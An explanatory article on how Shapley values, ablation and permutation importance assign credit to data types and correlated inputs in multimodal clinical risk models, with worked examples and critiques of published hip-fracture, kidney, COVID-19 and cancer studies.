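A correctly computed, clearly labeled score can still assign a large share of importance to data that add no accuracy. This happened in *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models. A clinical use case* (van de Beld, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), which presents a model that predicts death within 30 days of hip fracture surgery. Of the 1,669 patients, all at least 71 years old, 131 (7.8%) died. The model combines five data types: 76 "static" items known before surgery (such as laboratory results and whether the patient needed help getting out of bed), a hip X-ray, a chest X-ray, vital signs during the operation, and the drugs given during it.

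| Data type | AUC with this data type alone | Relative weight in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Static data | 0.78 | 70.3% |
| Hip X-ray | 0.50 | 7.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.50 | 7.3% |
| Vital signs | 0.49 | 10.4% |
| Drugs given in surgery | not reported | 5.0% |

The full model also had an AUC of 0.78, so the four added data types received about 30% of the weight without improving the ranking of patients. The order of their weights is also odd, because vital signs, which predicted no better than chance, received the most and drugs received the least. A model with vital signs and drugs reached an AUC of 0.57, so the drugs may have provided what little predictive information the four data types contained.

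### How an input can earn weight without adding accuracy

The weights come from Shapley values for the predicted probability. They measure how far each data type moved the prediction, whether or not that made the prediction more accurate. Gapp and colleagues call such measures performance-agnostic, as opposed to performance-dependent.

Suppose a model starts every patient at a risk of 0.40. Static data move half the patients up to 0.70 and the other half down to 0.10, and vital signs then add or subtract 0.05 at random. The final risks are 0.65 or 0.75 in the first half and 0.05 or 0.15 in the second, so everyone in the first half still ranks above everyone in the second. The AUC therefore stays the same on average, but vital signs get 14% of the weight, or 0.05 / (0.30 + 0.05).

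Models learn to make such useless movements by overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training patients that don't recur in others. Van de Beld and colleagues report that their models with static data or vital signs overfitted, and that the usual remedies did not solve the problem. They trained on half the patients, of whom only about 65 died. A network that processes hours of vital signs can easily find some pattern that separates 65 patients from the rest, and the fusion layer then learns to use it. In new patients, the same pattern moves predictions more or less at random. A possible sign of this is that the weight of vital signs varied widely over 25 training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points, as large as its mean.

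The added data may still be useful despite the equal AUCs. The AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, which could hide a small gain. The X-rays may also contain information that this model failed to extract, since an earlier team reached AUCs of 0.67 and 0.70 with hip and chest X-rays. Van de Beld and colleagues suggest that their smaller dataset and smaller network explain the difference. Still, the added data received 30% of this model's weight without measurably improving its AUC, so their suggestion that future models could use only the data known before surgery is sensible.

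### Three shares for the same drug records

The direct way to find out what a data type adds is ablation, in which developers retrain the model without it and compare the accuracy. Even then, they can turn the results into very different shares. Take an invented model with imaging, numerical data and drug records, retrained on every combination:

| Data types | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Imaging | 0.70 |
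| Numerical | 0.76 |
| Drugs | 0.66 |
| Imaging + numerical | 0.80 |
| Imaging + drugs | 0.74 |
| Numerical + drugs | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.81 |

The solo gain is the AUC of a model using only one data type minus 0.50, which is 0.16 for drug records. The drop-one loss is the fall in AUC when developers remove one data type from the full model, which is 0.81 − 0.80 = 0.01 for drug records.

The Shapley value for drug records is the average of what they add across all six orders in which the three data types can be added to the model. Drug records add 0.16 in the two orders where they come first and 0.01 in the two where they come last. When they come second, they add 0.04 after imaging and 0.01 after numerical data. The average is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 6 = 0.065. The same calculation gives 0.100 for imaging and 0.145 for numerical data, and the three values add up to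 0.31, the full model's gain over chance.

| Measure | Imaging | Numerical | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo gain | 0.20 (32%) | 0.26 (42%) | 0.16 (26%) |
| Drop-one loss | 0.04 (33%) | 0.07 (58%) | 0.01 (8%) |
| Shapley value | 0.100 (32%) | 0.145 (47%) | 0.065 (21%) |

A chart could thus truthfully give drug records 26%, 8% or 21%. Which figure a committee needs depends on what it is deciding:

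- **Solo gain** helps to choose a data type when only one will be available, for example for a first estimate before any test results arrive.
- **Drop-one loss** helps to decide whether to keep collecting a data type when all the others will stay. A hospital that would have to pay to link its pharmacy system to this model should look at the 0.01.
- **The Shapley value** divides the credit for the whole gain. It suits a general description of the model, but it averages over situations that the hospital may never face, such as having drug records and nothing else.

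The rows also have different totals, so the 8% for drug records is a share of 0.12, while the 21% is a share of 0.31. The raw difference in AUC is more useful for a purchasing decision than either percentage.

Removing data types one at a time also doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when two are removed together. Removing numerical data lowers accuracy by 0.07 and removing drug records lowers it by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.11, because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. A committee that wants to drop several inputs should ask for a model that uses none of them.

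The order of care often determines which comparison is relevant. If the laboratory values and drug records are already in the patient's file when a doctor considers a scan, the relevant gain for imaging is the increase from 0.77 to 0.81.

### What counts as the starting point

In 2022, Soenksen and colleagues trained 14,324 models in their HAIM framework, covering every combination of their data sources. To predict death and length of stay, they used eleven sources, which required 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 models for each outcome. For each of the ten chest diagnoses, they left out the radiology notes, because the correct answers came from those notes, and trained 1,023 models on the other ten sources. Training this many models was feasible because they kept the encoders fixed and retrained only the final decision-tree model. A team with four data types needs just 15 models, so the number of combinations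 is rarely a good reason to skip this check.

Accuracy generally rose with each added data type, but by less each time, which Soenksen and colleagues attribute to overlapping information. They also found that some added sources made the model worse in certain combinations. Their headline improvement of 6–33% needs care because it compares multimodal models with the average single-source model. In the invented example, the full model's AUC is 15% higher than the average of the three single-type models (0.71) but only 7% higher than the best one (0.76). The best one is the fairer comparison because a hospital would use it. The median gain of 0.042 in Feng's audit is measured against the best single-type model.

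Shapley values also depend on the AUC assigned to a model with no data. Wang, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Multimodal Risk Prediction with Physiological Signals, Medical Images and Clinical Notes*, set it to 0, whereas Soenksen and colleagues used 0.5. With three data types, using 0 adds 0.5 / 3 = 0.167 to every Shapley value. A data type of random numbers would therefore get 0.167, or 21% of the total if the full model's AUC were 0.81.

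Their model for predicting hospital stays longer than seven days shows the effect. Chest X-rays alone had an AUC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. In the late-fusion design, adding them to tabular records and notes raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.736. Yet X-rays received 22% of the total Shapley value, compared with 45% for records and 33% for notes. Subtracting 0.167 from each Shapley value changes the shares to about 70% for records, 32% for notes and −2% for X-rays.

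Wang and colleagues concluded that all three data types help. Their AUCs support this for death in hospital, where adding X-rays raised the late-fusion AUC from 0.799 to 0.823. But for readmission within 30 days, adding X-rays to records and notes lowered the AUC in all three fusion designs.

### What recent ablations have found

Some models gain accuracy from each data type. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* describes a model for ventilated patients that combines clinical measurements with ultrasound videos of the diaphragm. It had an AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.811 for clinical data alone and 0.749 for video alone (P < 0.001 for both comparisons). Adding video to the clinical data therefore raised the AUC by 0.091, and adding clinical data to the video raised it by 0.153.

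In other studies the gain is small and the reported weight hides it. Khan, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes*, predicted admission to intensive care from emergency records and one CT slice per patient. Their late-fusion model performed best with a weight of 0.50 on each data type, which they read as "equal contribution from both modalities". The AUC was 0.715 with records, 0.772 with CT and 0.782 with both. These three numbers allow the other shares to be worked out:

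| Measure | CT | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion weight | 50% | 50% |
| Solo gain | 56% | 44% |
| Shapley value | 60% | 40% |
| Drop-one loss | 87% | 13% |

Removing the records lowers accuracy by 0.010 and removing the CT lowers it by 0.067, so "equal contribution" poorly describes what each adds. Elsewhere, Khan and colleagues are more careful, calling the gain over CT alone modest and noting that without a measure of uncertainty it doesn't establish that the combined model is better.

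The order of importance can even reverse depending on whether each data type is tested alone or removed from the full model. *Multimodal deep learning for predicting PD-L1 biomarker and clinical immunotherapy outcomes* reports AUCs for one-year survival in oesophageal cancer. Clinical variables alone reached 0.785, tissue slides 0.761 and CT 0.705, so CT looks least important. But the full model reached 0.802, and CT is the most important by the removal test, since removing it lowered the AUC by 0.051, compared with 0.046 for slides and 0.036 for clinical variables.

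In this study, adding CT to the clinical variables lowered the AUC from 0.785 to 0.756, and adding slides instead lowered it to 0.751. A well-trained model should learn to ignore an input that doesn't help, so losses of about 0.03 suggest overfitting or chance. For a hospital that has CT scans but no digitised slides, the clinical-only model would be the better choice, whatever CT's share of the importance score in the full model.

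Missing data complicate these comparisons, because models tested on different patients are not comparable. Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*, studied 317 patients who received immunotherapy for lung cancer. Only 80 had all four data types, so the team compared every combination on those 80. The best model for predicting death within a year used clinical data, PET/CT and gene expression, but not pathology slides. Its AUC was 0.81, against 0.75 for gene expression alone. Captier and colleagues list significant improvements over the other three data types, but not over gene expression. The AUC of 0.81 is also probably partly due to luck, because it is the highest of 11 combinations tested on so few patients.

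Restricting the comparison to patients with complete data made it fairer, but it also changed the population. Only one of these 80 patients had a poor performance status (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities), compared with 35 of the other 237. The results therefore provide little evidence about frail patients.

Sometimes the definition of the outcome favours one data type. *Deep learning-based early prediction of carotid plaque response to lipid-lowering therapy* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used repeated ultrasound scans and clinical data. After six months of scans, the AUC was 0.820 with imaging alone, 0.532 with clinical data alone and 0.866 with both. Imaging had an advantage because the outcome was itself a change in the plaque on ultrasound at 12 months. The clinical data might do better at predicting strokes, which the study did not use as the outcome.

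The clinical data still added 0.046 to the AUC. The same gain can mean more when the starting AUC is higher. In *Multimodal Fusion of Echocardiogram Images and Electronic Medical Records for Heart Disease*, adding images to records also raised the AUC for predicting heart failure by 0.046, from 0.944 to 0.990. The share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 5.6% to 1.0%, a reduction of more than four fifths. In the carotid study, it fell by about a quarter, from 18.0% to 13.4%.

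Large studies can show that a gain is small. Alipour (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Modal Data Fusion Approaches for Predictive Clinical Models*, predicted kidney disease in about 40,000 patients with type 2 diabetes. The best model with one data type had an AUC of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.71–0.75), and the best multimodal model had 0.74 (0.72–0.76), a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second project, with 202 sarcoma patients, the combined model had an AUC of 0.80, but the confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.95, was too wide to show whether the model was mediocre or excellent.

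### Can a low image rank justify fewer biopsies?

A low score can influence care as much as a high one. In *A multi-modal fusion model with enhanced feature representation for chronic kidney disease*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the disease would progress within three years. They used clinical data, urine proteins, urine metabolites (small molecules produced by metabolism) and kidney biopsy images from 259 patients, 106 of whom had disease that progressed. Integrated gradients ranked the images last, whether or not the disease progressed. From this, the researchers inferred that "we can reduce the use of kidney biopsy".

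The ranking alone can't support this, because integrated gradients measure what moves the model's output. The study's ablation is much better evidence:

| Model | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four data types | 0.887 | – |
| Without biopsy images | 0.875 | 0.012 |
| Without proteins | 0.864 | 0.023 |
| Without clinical data | 0.862 | 0.025 |
| Without metabolites | 0.853 | 0.034 |

Here, too, the images matter least, but removing them may not have removed all the information from the biopsy. The clinical data that Qiao and colleagues collected include the pathological diagnosis, which normally comes from examining the biopsy. A proper test would be to retrain the model without any data that depends on the biopsy.

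The images may also have scored low because the model extracted information from them poorly. A network trained on the images alone, from fewer than 259 patients, had an AUC of 0.683. A pathologist's grading of the scarring might add more accuracy.

The best support for the inference comes from a separate group of 81 patients at the same hospital. The researchers had no biopsy images for this group, and the pathological diagnosis was unknown for 69% of the patients, yet the model with the other three data types reached 0.872. This suggests that good predictions are possible with little information from a biopsy. Without images, though, the result can't show how much a biopsy would have added for these patients.

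Even if a model could predict progression perfectly, doctors would still have other reasons to do a biopsy. They use biopsies to identify the type of kidney disease and choose a treatment, and the study did not test whether they could do this without one.

### The evidence needed before dropping a test

An ablation used to justify dropping a test needs a confidence interval for the difference in AUC between the models with and without that test, measured on the same patients. For the kidney study, the standard formula for an AUC's sampling error gives a rough 95% interval from a gain of about 0.02 to a loss of about 0.04 when the images are removed, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' errors. Researchers should also state in advance the largest loss they would accept. If that limit were 0.02, the kidney data could not rule out a larger loss.

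Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, needs a separate check because the AUC doesn't measure it. The hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.78, but its average predicted risk in the training patients was 36.2%, though only 7.8% of all patients died. The training procedure gave extra weight to deaths, which probably explains the difference. A doctor who acted on every predicted risk above 10% would treat far too many people.

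Decision-curve analysis asks whether using the model leads to better decisions. It starts from a threshold probability, p, above which the doctor would act. Acting at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. He, Luo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Multimodal Data Fusion Algorithm MULTINet in Postoperative Risk Assessment*, give the usual formula:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

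TP is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, FP is the number above it who don't, and N is the total number of patients. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will progress, and the risk threshold is 10%. With biopsy images, a model flags 80 of the patients who will progress and 180 who will not, so its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060. Without the images, it flags 78 and 189, for a net benefit of 0.078 − 0.189/9 = 0.057. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, so both models are useful. The images add 0.003, equivalent to finding three more patients per 1,000, or one for every 333 biopsies, with no extra false alarms. A committee can weigh that gain against the pain, cost and complications of the procedure.

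The COVID-19 study shows why the AUC can't replace this analysis. Of the 157 test patients, 27 needed intensive care. At a cut-off of 0.5, the CT model found 12 of them, with 18 false alarms. The combined model had a higher AUC but found only 9, with 2 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as much as a missed patient, as it does at a threshold of 50%, the combined model is better (net benefit 0.045 against −0.038). But the CT model found three more patients with 16 more false alarms, so a hospital willing to accept six false alarms to find one more patient would prefer the CT model, unless a lower cut-off improved the combined model.

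Decision curves also need enough events. He and colleagues found that their multimodal model for predicting death after catheter-based heart valve replacement had the highest net benefit, but their data contain only 32 deaths among 761 procedures. Their curves also mainly compare algorithms, whereas judging a data type requires comparing models with and without it. *Multimodal Integration of Ambulatory ECG and Clinical Features for Sudden Cardiac Death* comes closer to this by plotting models that use one data type alongside combined models.

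Finally, all these comparisons should cover the subgroups in which the test might matter most, because a small average loss of accuracy can hide a large one in a few patients. In the kidney study, the full model had an AUC of 0.843 in patients with IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidney, and 0.920 in the others. A useful comparison would measure how much the AUC falls in each group without biopsy information. It should include patients whose doctors are unsure whether to perform a biopsy, since they are the ones whose care would change, but all 259 patients in the main dataset had already had one.

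## Work out how correlated inputs divide the credit

In the kidney study, the clinical data probably overlapped with the biopsy images. Such overlap is normal because a disease usually affects several measurements at once. In heart failure, fluid backs up into the lungs and appears as congestion on a chest X-ray. The strained heart muscle releases more natriuretic peptide, a hormone that blood tests measure. The doctor then prescribes a diuretic to remove the fluid. A model that predicts death in hospital may therefore receive evidence of the same illness from the X-ray, the blood test and the drug record.

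Correlation measures how closely two inputs rise and fall together. It is 0 if they have no straight-line relation and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. Suppose heart failure accounts for 90% of the variation in both lung congestion and peptide level, and unrelated noise accounts for the rest. Their correlation is then 0.9, and a model can make almost the same predictions from either input or a mixture of the two. An importance score still has to divide the credit between them, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst fills in a missing input.

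### The linear case with two inputs

Let x₁ be the degree of congestion and x₂ the peptide level, both rescaled to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation, ρ, is 0.9. The model is f = x₁, so it uses the X-ray but not the peptide level. For a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both, the prediction is 1, compared with an average prediction of 0.

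The Shapley formula divides this difference of 1 using the model's average output for every set of known inputs. Marginal Shapley values fill in a missing input with values from all patients, while conditional ones use only values from patients who share the known input. With these distributions, the expected value of one input is ρ times the value of the other, so a patient with a peptide level of 1 has an expected congestion of 0.9.

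| Known inputs | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X-ray only | 1 | 1 |
| Peptide only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, the peptide adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so the X-ray gets 1 and the peptide 0. In the conditional column, the peptide adds 0.9 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 0.45. The X-ray adds 1 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. In a chart of conditional values, the blood test would get 45% of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

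The same steps work for any linear model f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. If only x₁ is known, the expected output is b₁x₁ + b₂ρx₁, because ρx₁ is the best guess for x₂. If only x₂ is known, it is b₂x₂ + b₁ρx₂. Averaging what x₁ adds in the two orders gives the formula in Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*:

marginal value of x₁ = b₁x₁

conditional value of x₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

Swapping the subscripts gives the values for x₂. The extra term moves credit from one input to the other without changing the total, and it disappears when ρ is 0. If f = x₁, the model ignores x₂, but x₂ still gets a credit of (ρ/2)x₂. When x₂ = 1, this credit is 0.45 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.15 for ρ = 0.3.

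Now compare three models that all predict 1 for this patient:

| Model | Correlation of its predictions with those of f = x₁ | Marginal values (X-ray, peptide) | Conditional values (X-ray, peptide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.97 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.93 | 2.00, −1.00 | 0.65, 0.35 |

The top two models would be hard to tell apart by their predictions, yet marginal values give the X-ray 100% of the credit in one and 50% in the other. Chance can determine which of the two a training run produces. In the bottom model, the two inputs have opposite effects that mostly cancel. A chart of absolute marginal values would show a 67% to 33% split, but the total would be three times as large as the prediction. Conditional values change much less from model to model because they depend on the correlation in the data as well as on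 the coefficients.

Conditional values also depend on which inputs the analyst includes in the explanation. Suppose the analyst adds a diuretic score that has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other inputs and a value of 1 for this patient. The model is still f = x₁. The conditional values are now 0.38 for the X-ray and 0.31 each for the peptide and the diuretic, so the only input the model uses gets less than half the credit.

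### The dispute over which values to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is an error to give credit to an input the model doesn't read. In their example, two yes/no inputs always agree and the model copies one of them, but conditional values split the credit equally between the two. They distinguish a patient's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A patient with a higher peptide level probably has more congested lungs too, but entering a higher peptide level doesn't change the X-ray. To measure an input's effect on the output, the analyst should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, which is how marginal values work. This argument concerns only cause and effect inside the computer, so it requires no assumptions about heart failure.

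Rozenfeld goes further and calls conditional values "fundamentally unsound" from a causal perspective. He shows that, with two inputs, they equal the average of two sets of scores, one calculated as if x₁ caused x₂ and the other as if x₂ caused x₁. The mathematics is correct, but the verdict seems too strong, because a conditional value can also be read without assuming any causes. It describes how the best guess of the model's output changes as the inputs become known. If all we know is that the peptide level is 1, then 0.9 is the best guess of what the X-ray model will predict. But it would be a mistake to read the resulting 0.45 as a measure of how much the model uses the peptide level.

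The argument for conditional values is that marginal values depend on predictions for unlikely or impossible patients. Filling in inputs without regard to the known ones can combine severely congested lungs with a normal peptide level, or a height of 1.80 m and a weight of 50 kg with a body mass index of 40. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP, which fills in values this way, can give completely wrong answers when inputs are highly dependent.

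They tested this in simulations with three inputs. In the simplest one, with a linear model and normally distributed inputs, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy by closeness to the true conditional values, so the simulations show that marginal values are poor estimates of conditional ones and can't show which a reader should want. Impossible patients also do the least harm in a linear model, because its formula applies equally well everywhere.

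The harm can be serious in flexible models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack in which a model relies entirely on a sensitive characteristic, such as racial background, for realistic inputs but behaves differently on unrealistic ones. The explanation software mixes in so many unrealistic inputs that the sensitive characteristic gets no credit. A hospital that relies on a vendor's SHAP chart as proof of fairness would miss the model's use of that characteristic.

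Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, keeps the marginal approach but excludes unrealistic combinations of inputs, for example using a classifier trained to recognise them. This protects against the attack but only partly resolves the dispute. If two inputs always agree, only combinations in which they match are realistic. Excluding the rest leaves the same averages as the conditional approach, so the unread input again gets half the credit.

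Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the example favoring the marginal approach, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, as expected, because resetting an input that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

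To illustrate the case for conditional values, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a relevant gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through correlated genes that it had kept. A gene that doesn't affect the response can get credit in the same way, so such a ranking is a list of candidates for further tests.

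Chen and colleagues also show the difference on health data. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US national health survey. Body mass index was left out of the model, so its marginal values were zero, but its conditional values were not, and including it in the explanation reduced the importance of the other inputs. A hospital could use conditional values to check whether a model that excludes ethnicity still depends on it indirectly, although Chen and colleagues admit that a simple check of correlations could reveal that too.

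Their view is the most useful of these for a clinical reader. Marginal values are suited to finding out what a particular model responds to, provided its predictions for unrealistic inputs are not driving the result. Conditional values are suited to finding out which measurements carry related information. A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for the peptide test needs an ablation instead of either.

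### Which values the software computes

A study that reports SHAP values may have estimated either marginal or conditional ones, depending on the algorithm. SHAP's inventors defined it with conditional averages but suggested marginal ones as a practical approximation. According to the 2022 survey of Shapley algorithms by Chen and colleagues, KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and the "interventional" version of TreeSHAP estimate marginal values, while the "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP roughly approximates conditional ones. Aas and colleagues warn that TreeSHAP can estimate conditional values very inaccurately when inputs are dependent.

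A paper's formula may not show how its scores divide credit among correlated inputs. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score from blood tests and other clinical measurements. They define SHAP with conditional averages but calculate it with DeepExplainer, the program for DeepSHAP, and 100 background patients. Readers who rely on the formula would expect the scores to share credit among correlated blood tests, but DeepSHAP is designed to estimate marginal values. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value "an underdetermined quantity" if its report doesn't state how missing inputs were handled.

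Marginal values are popular partly because they are easy to calculate, since the software only has to fill in missing inputs with values from other patients. Conditional values require estimating what values the missing inputs are likely to take given the known ones. Looking for patients who match exactly rarely works because, as Chen and colleagues point out, hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. Aas and colleagues instead give more weight to patients who are similar on the known inputs. In their simulations, this worked very well with up to about three known inputs, but with more than that it did worse than assuming a normal distribution.

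In a multimodal model, the task is much harder. Estimating which X-rays are likely given a certain peptide level and a diuretic prescription may require a second model that generates X-rays. Any error in that model becomes an error in the score, and it's difficult to detect because nobody knows the true distribution. A study that reports conditional values for images should therefore describe the second model and how well it performed.

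### Why considering every subset is not enough

Correlation between inputs affects SHAP scores through the analyst's decision about what the model outputs when inputs are missing. The Shapley formula divides the credit only after that decision. Both columns in the X-ray example cover every subset of inputs, yet one divides the credit 100:0 and the other 55:45, so covering every subset does not make correlation harmless, as a common defence of SHAP claims it does.

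The mathematical guarantees have the same limit. One is that an input gets a score of zero if it adds nothing to any subset. In the conditional column, the peptide adds 0.9 to the empty set, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it, even though the model ignores it. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing guarantees about the table of averages with guarantees about the model. With marginal values, an input the model ignores gets zero. But those values are calculated from the model's coefficients, so they cannot correct for training that divided the weight arbitrarily between two near-duplicates.

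Retraining the model on every subset, as Soenksen and colleagues did, avoids these problems but still divides credit among correlated inputs. Suppose a peptide level alone gives an AUC of 0.80, which is 0.30 above chance, and someone enters it into the dataset twice. Each copy adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each averages 0.15. With three copies, each gets 0.10. The peptide level is as informative as before, but each copy's score is lower, so in a ranking of single inputs it could rank below a weaker test that has no duplicate.

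### What shuffling does to near-duplicates

Permutation importance can understate or overstate correlated inputs, depending on the model. It understates them in a linear model that shares the weight. Suppose the true outcome is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus random noise, and the model has learned exactly this. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the expected effect of shuffling one input in a linear model:

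average rise in squared error = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the input

With a variance of 1, shuffling either the X-ray or the peptide raises the average squared error by 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Shuffling them together, so that each patient receives another patient's complete pair, raises it by 1.9. The separate scores add up to 1.0, little more than half of that increase, because when only one input is shuffled, the intact one partly compensates for it.

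Shuffling tends to overstate the importance of correlated inputs in more flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs with known weights, then trained linear models, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. All three types of model ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above three others with the same true weight, and often above one whose true weight was 20% higher. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly.

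The cause is extrapolation, or making predictions for combinations of inputs that the model has never seen. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests its predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. A decision tree has no data on such cases, so it predicts from the training patients in the same final branch. In some trees, those patients resemble the case in only one of the two inputs. In another simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but shuffling x₂ still changed the forest's predictions because some trees had used x₂ as a stand-in for x₁. Away from the training data, neural networks' predictions instead vary widely from one trained network to the next.

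Larger datasets eliminated the overstatement when the correlation was low. When the correlation was high, the overstatement shrank but was still present with 5,000 observations, more than most of the clinical studies described so far had.

Shuffling a whole data type as a block removes only part of the problem, because an intact X-ray may still not fit the rest of the record. The shuffle may pair a healthy 30-year-old's chest X-ray with the record of a patient who has a very high peptide level and takes a large dose of diuretic. The loss of accuracy then partly reflects how the model handles contradictory inputs.

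### An input that helps by cancelling noise

Some inputs earn credit although they have no relation to the outcome at all. Suppose a wrist sensor measures a patient's pulse signal, but the reading also contains disturbance from arm movements. A second sensor records only the movements. If y is the true signal, which is also the outcome that the model must predict, then

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = the same noise

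The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers y perfectly. The movement sensor, x₂, is a suppressor variable, meaning that it does not help to predict y on its own but makes x₁ more useful.

Take a patient with y = 1 and noise of 2, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and assume that y and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal values are +3 and −2, so a chart of absolute shares would give the movement sensor 40%. Conditional values only reduce that share to 17%. If only x₁ is known, the best guess is that half of it is noise, so the expected output is 1.5. If only x₂ is known, the expected output is 0. The conditional values are therefore +1.25 and −0.25.

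In 2014, Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in linear models of brain recordings. They showed that a sensor that picks up only noise can have a large weight, so a map of the weights can highlight a brain region unrelated to the task. For linear models, they proposed replacing each weight with a measure of how the input varies together with the model's output. In the example, this gives x₁ a positive score and x₂ a score of zero. In 2023, Wilming, Haufe and colleagues derived formulas for many popular importance scores in a simple two-input classification problem. Most of the scores assigned importance to the suppressor.

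They see this as a serious limit on what importance scores can show. But the model does use x₂. If the movement sensor fails and reports zero, this patient's prediction rises from 1 to 3, and an engineer needs to know that. By Janzing and colleagues' standard, the score of −2 is correct.

Each side is right about a different question. A score of 40% correctly describes the model's response, but a clinician would be wrong to take it to mean that arm movements are a sign of disease. Dropping the suppressor, x₂, would still make the predictions worse in this example, because x₁ alone explains only half of the variation in y, while x₁ and x₂ together explain all of it.

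### Grouping correlated inputs

The simplest remedy is to score correlated inputs as one group. *groupShapley* (2021) does this by applying the Shapley formula to groups of features, and Aas and colleagues also propose combining the scores of dependent inputs. In the X-ray example, the pair gets a score of 1 with either marginal or conditional values. The choice between them no longer matters if the other groups are independent of this one.

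Analysts usually group a multimodal model's inputs by data type, but information overlaps between types. Heart failure affects the image, the laboratory values and the drug record, so scoring each type separately still divides the credit for the same illness. An analyst could instead group inputs from all three as "signs of heart failure". That group's score would probably be more stable and easier to interpret clinically, but it wouldn't show how much imaging contributed. A study could reasonably report scores for both groupings.

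The most reliable check that Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle two inputs together and retrain the model. A performance loss larger than the sum of the two separate losses suggests that the inputs overlap, as with the numerical data and drug records in the ablation example. With three data types, there are only three pairs to test.

### Shuffling only among similar patients

Conditional permutation avoids impossible combinations by swapping values only between patients who are similar on the other inputs. For example, a patient with a high peptide level and a diuretic prescription would be assigned the X-ray of another such patient. The resulting score measures what the X-ray adds to the information in the rest of the record.

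At a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variation in congestion remains once the peptide level is known. In the linear model that shares the weight equally, the scores for the X-ray and the peptide each fall from 0.5 to 2 × 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.095. They add up to 0.19, a tenth of the pair's score of 1.9. If a committee dropped both inputs because of these low scores, it would lose nearly all of the information they share.

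Removing an input and retraining has the same effect, as does shuffling it before retraining. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, all of these methods ranked the inputs in the same order and gave correlated inputs less importance. Dividing the conditional score by the remaining share of variation undoes the reduction (0.095 / 0.19 = 0.5), but this correction is exact only for linear models.

The method also depends on how well the analyst can estimate which values are plausible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three strategies that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One is a conditional version of permutation importance, and another uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome. The third restricts a type of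 plot that shows how predictions change as an input moves in small steps. These methods are practical for a table of laboratory values, but for an X-ray the analyst again needs a model that can generate plausible images.

### Removing the overlap beforehand

Decorrelation splits the inputs into uncorrelated parts. For example, an analyst can predict the peptide level from the X-ray and keep only the remainder, r = x₂ − 0.9x₁. The model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then becomes 0.95x₁ + 0.5r. The variance of r is 0.19, so the X-ray accounts for 95% of the variation in the predictions and the remainder for 5%.

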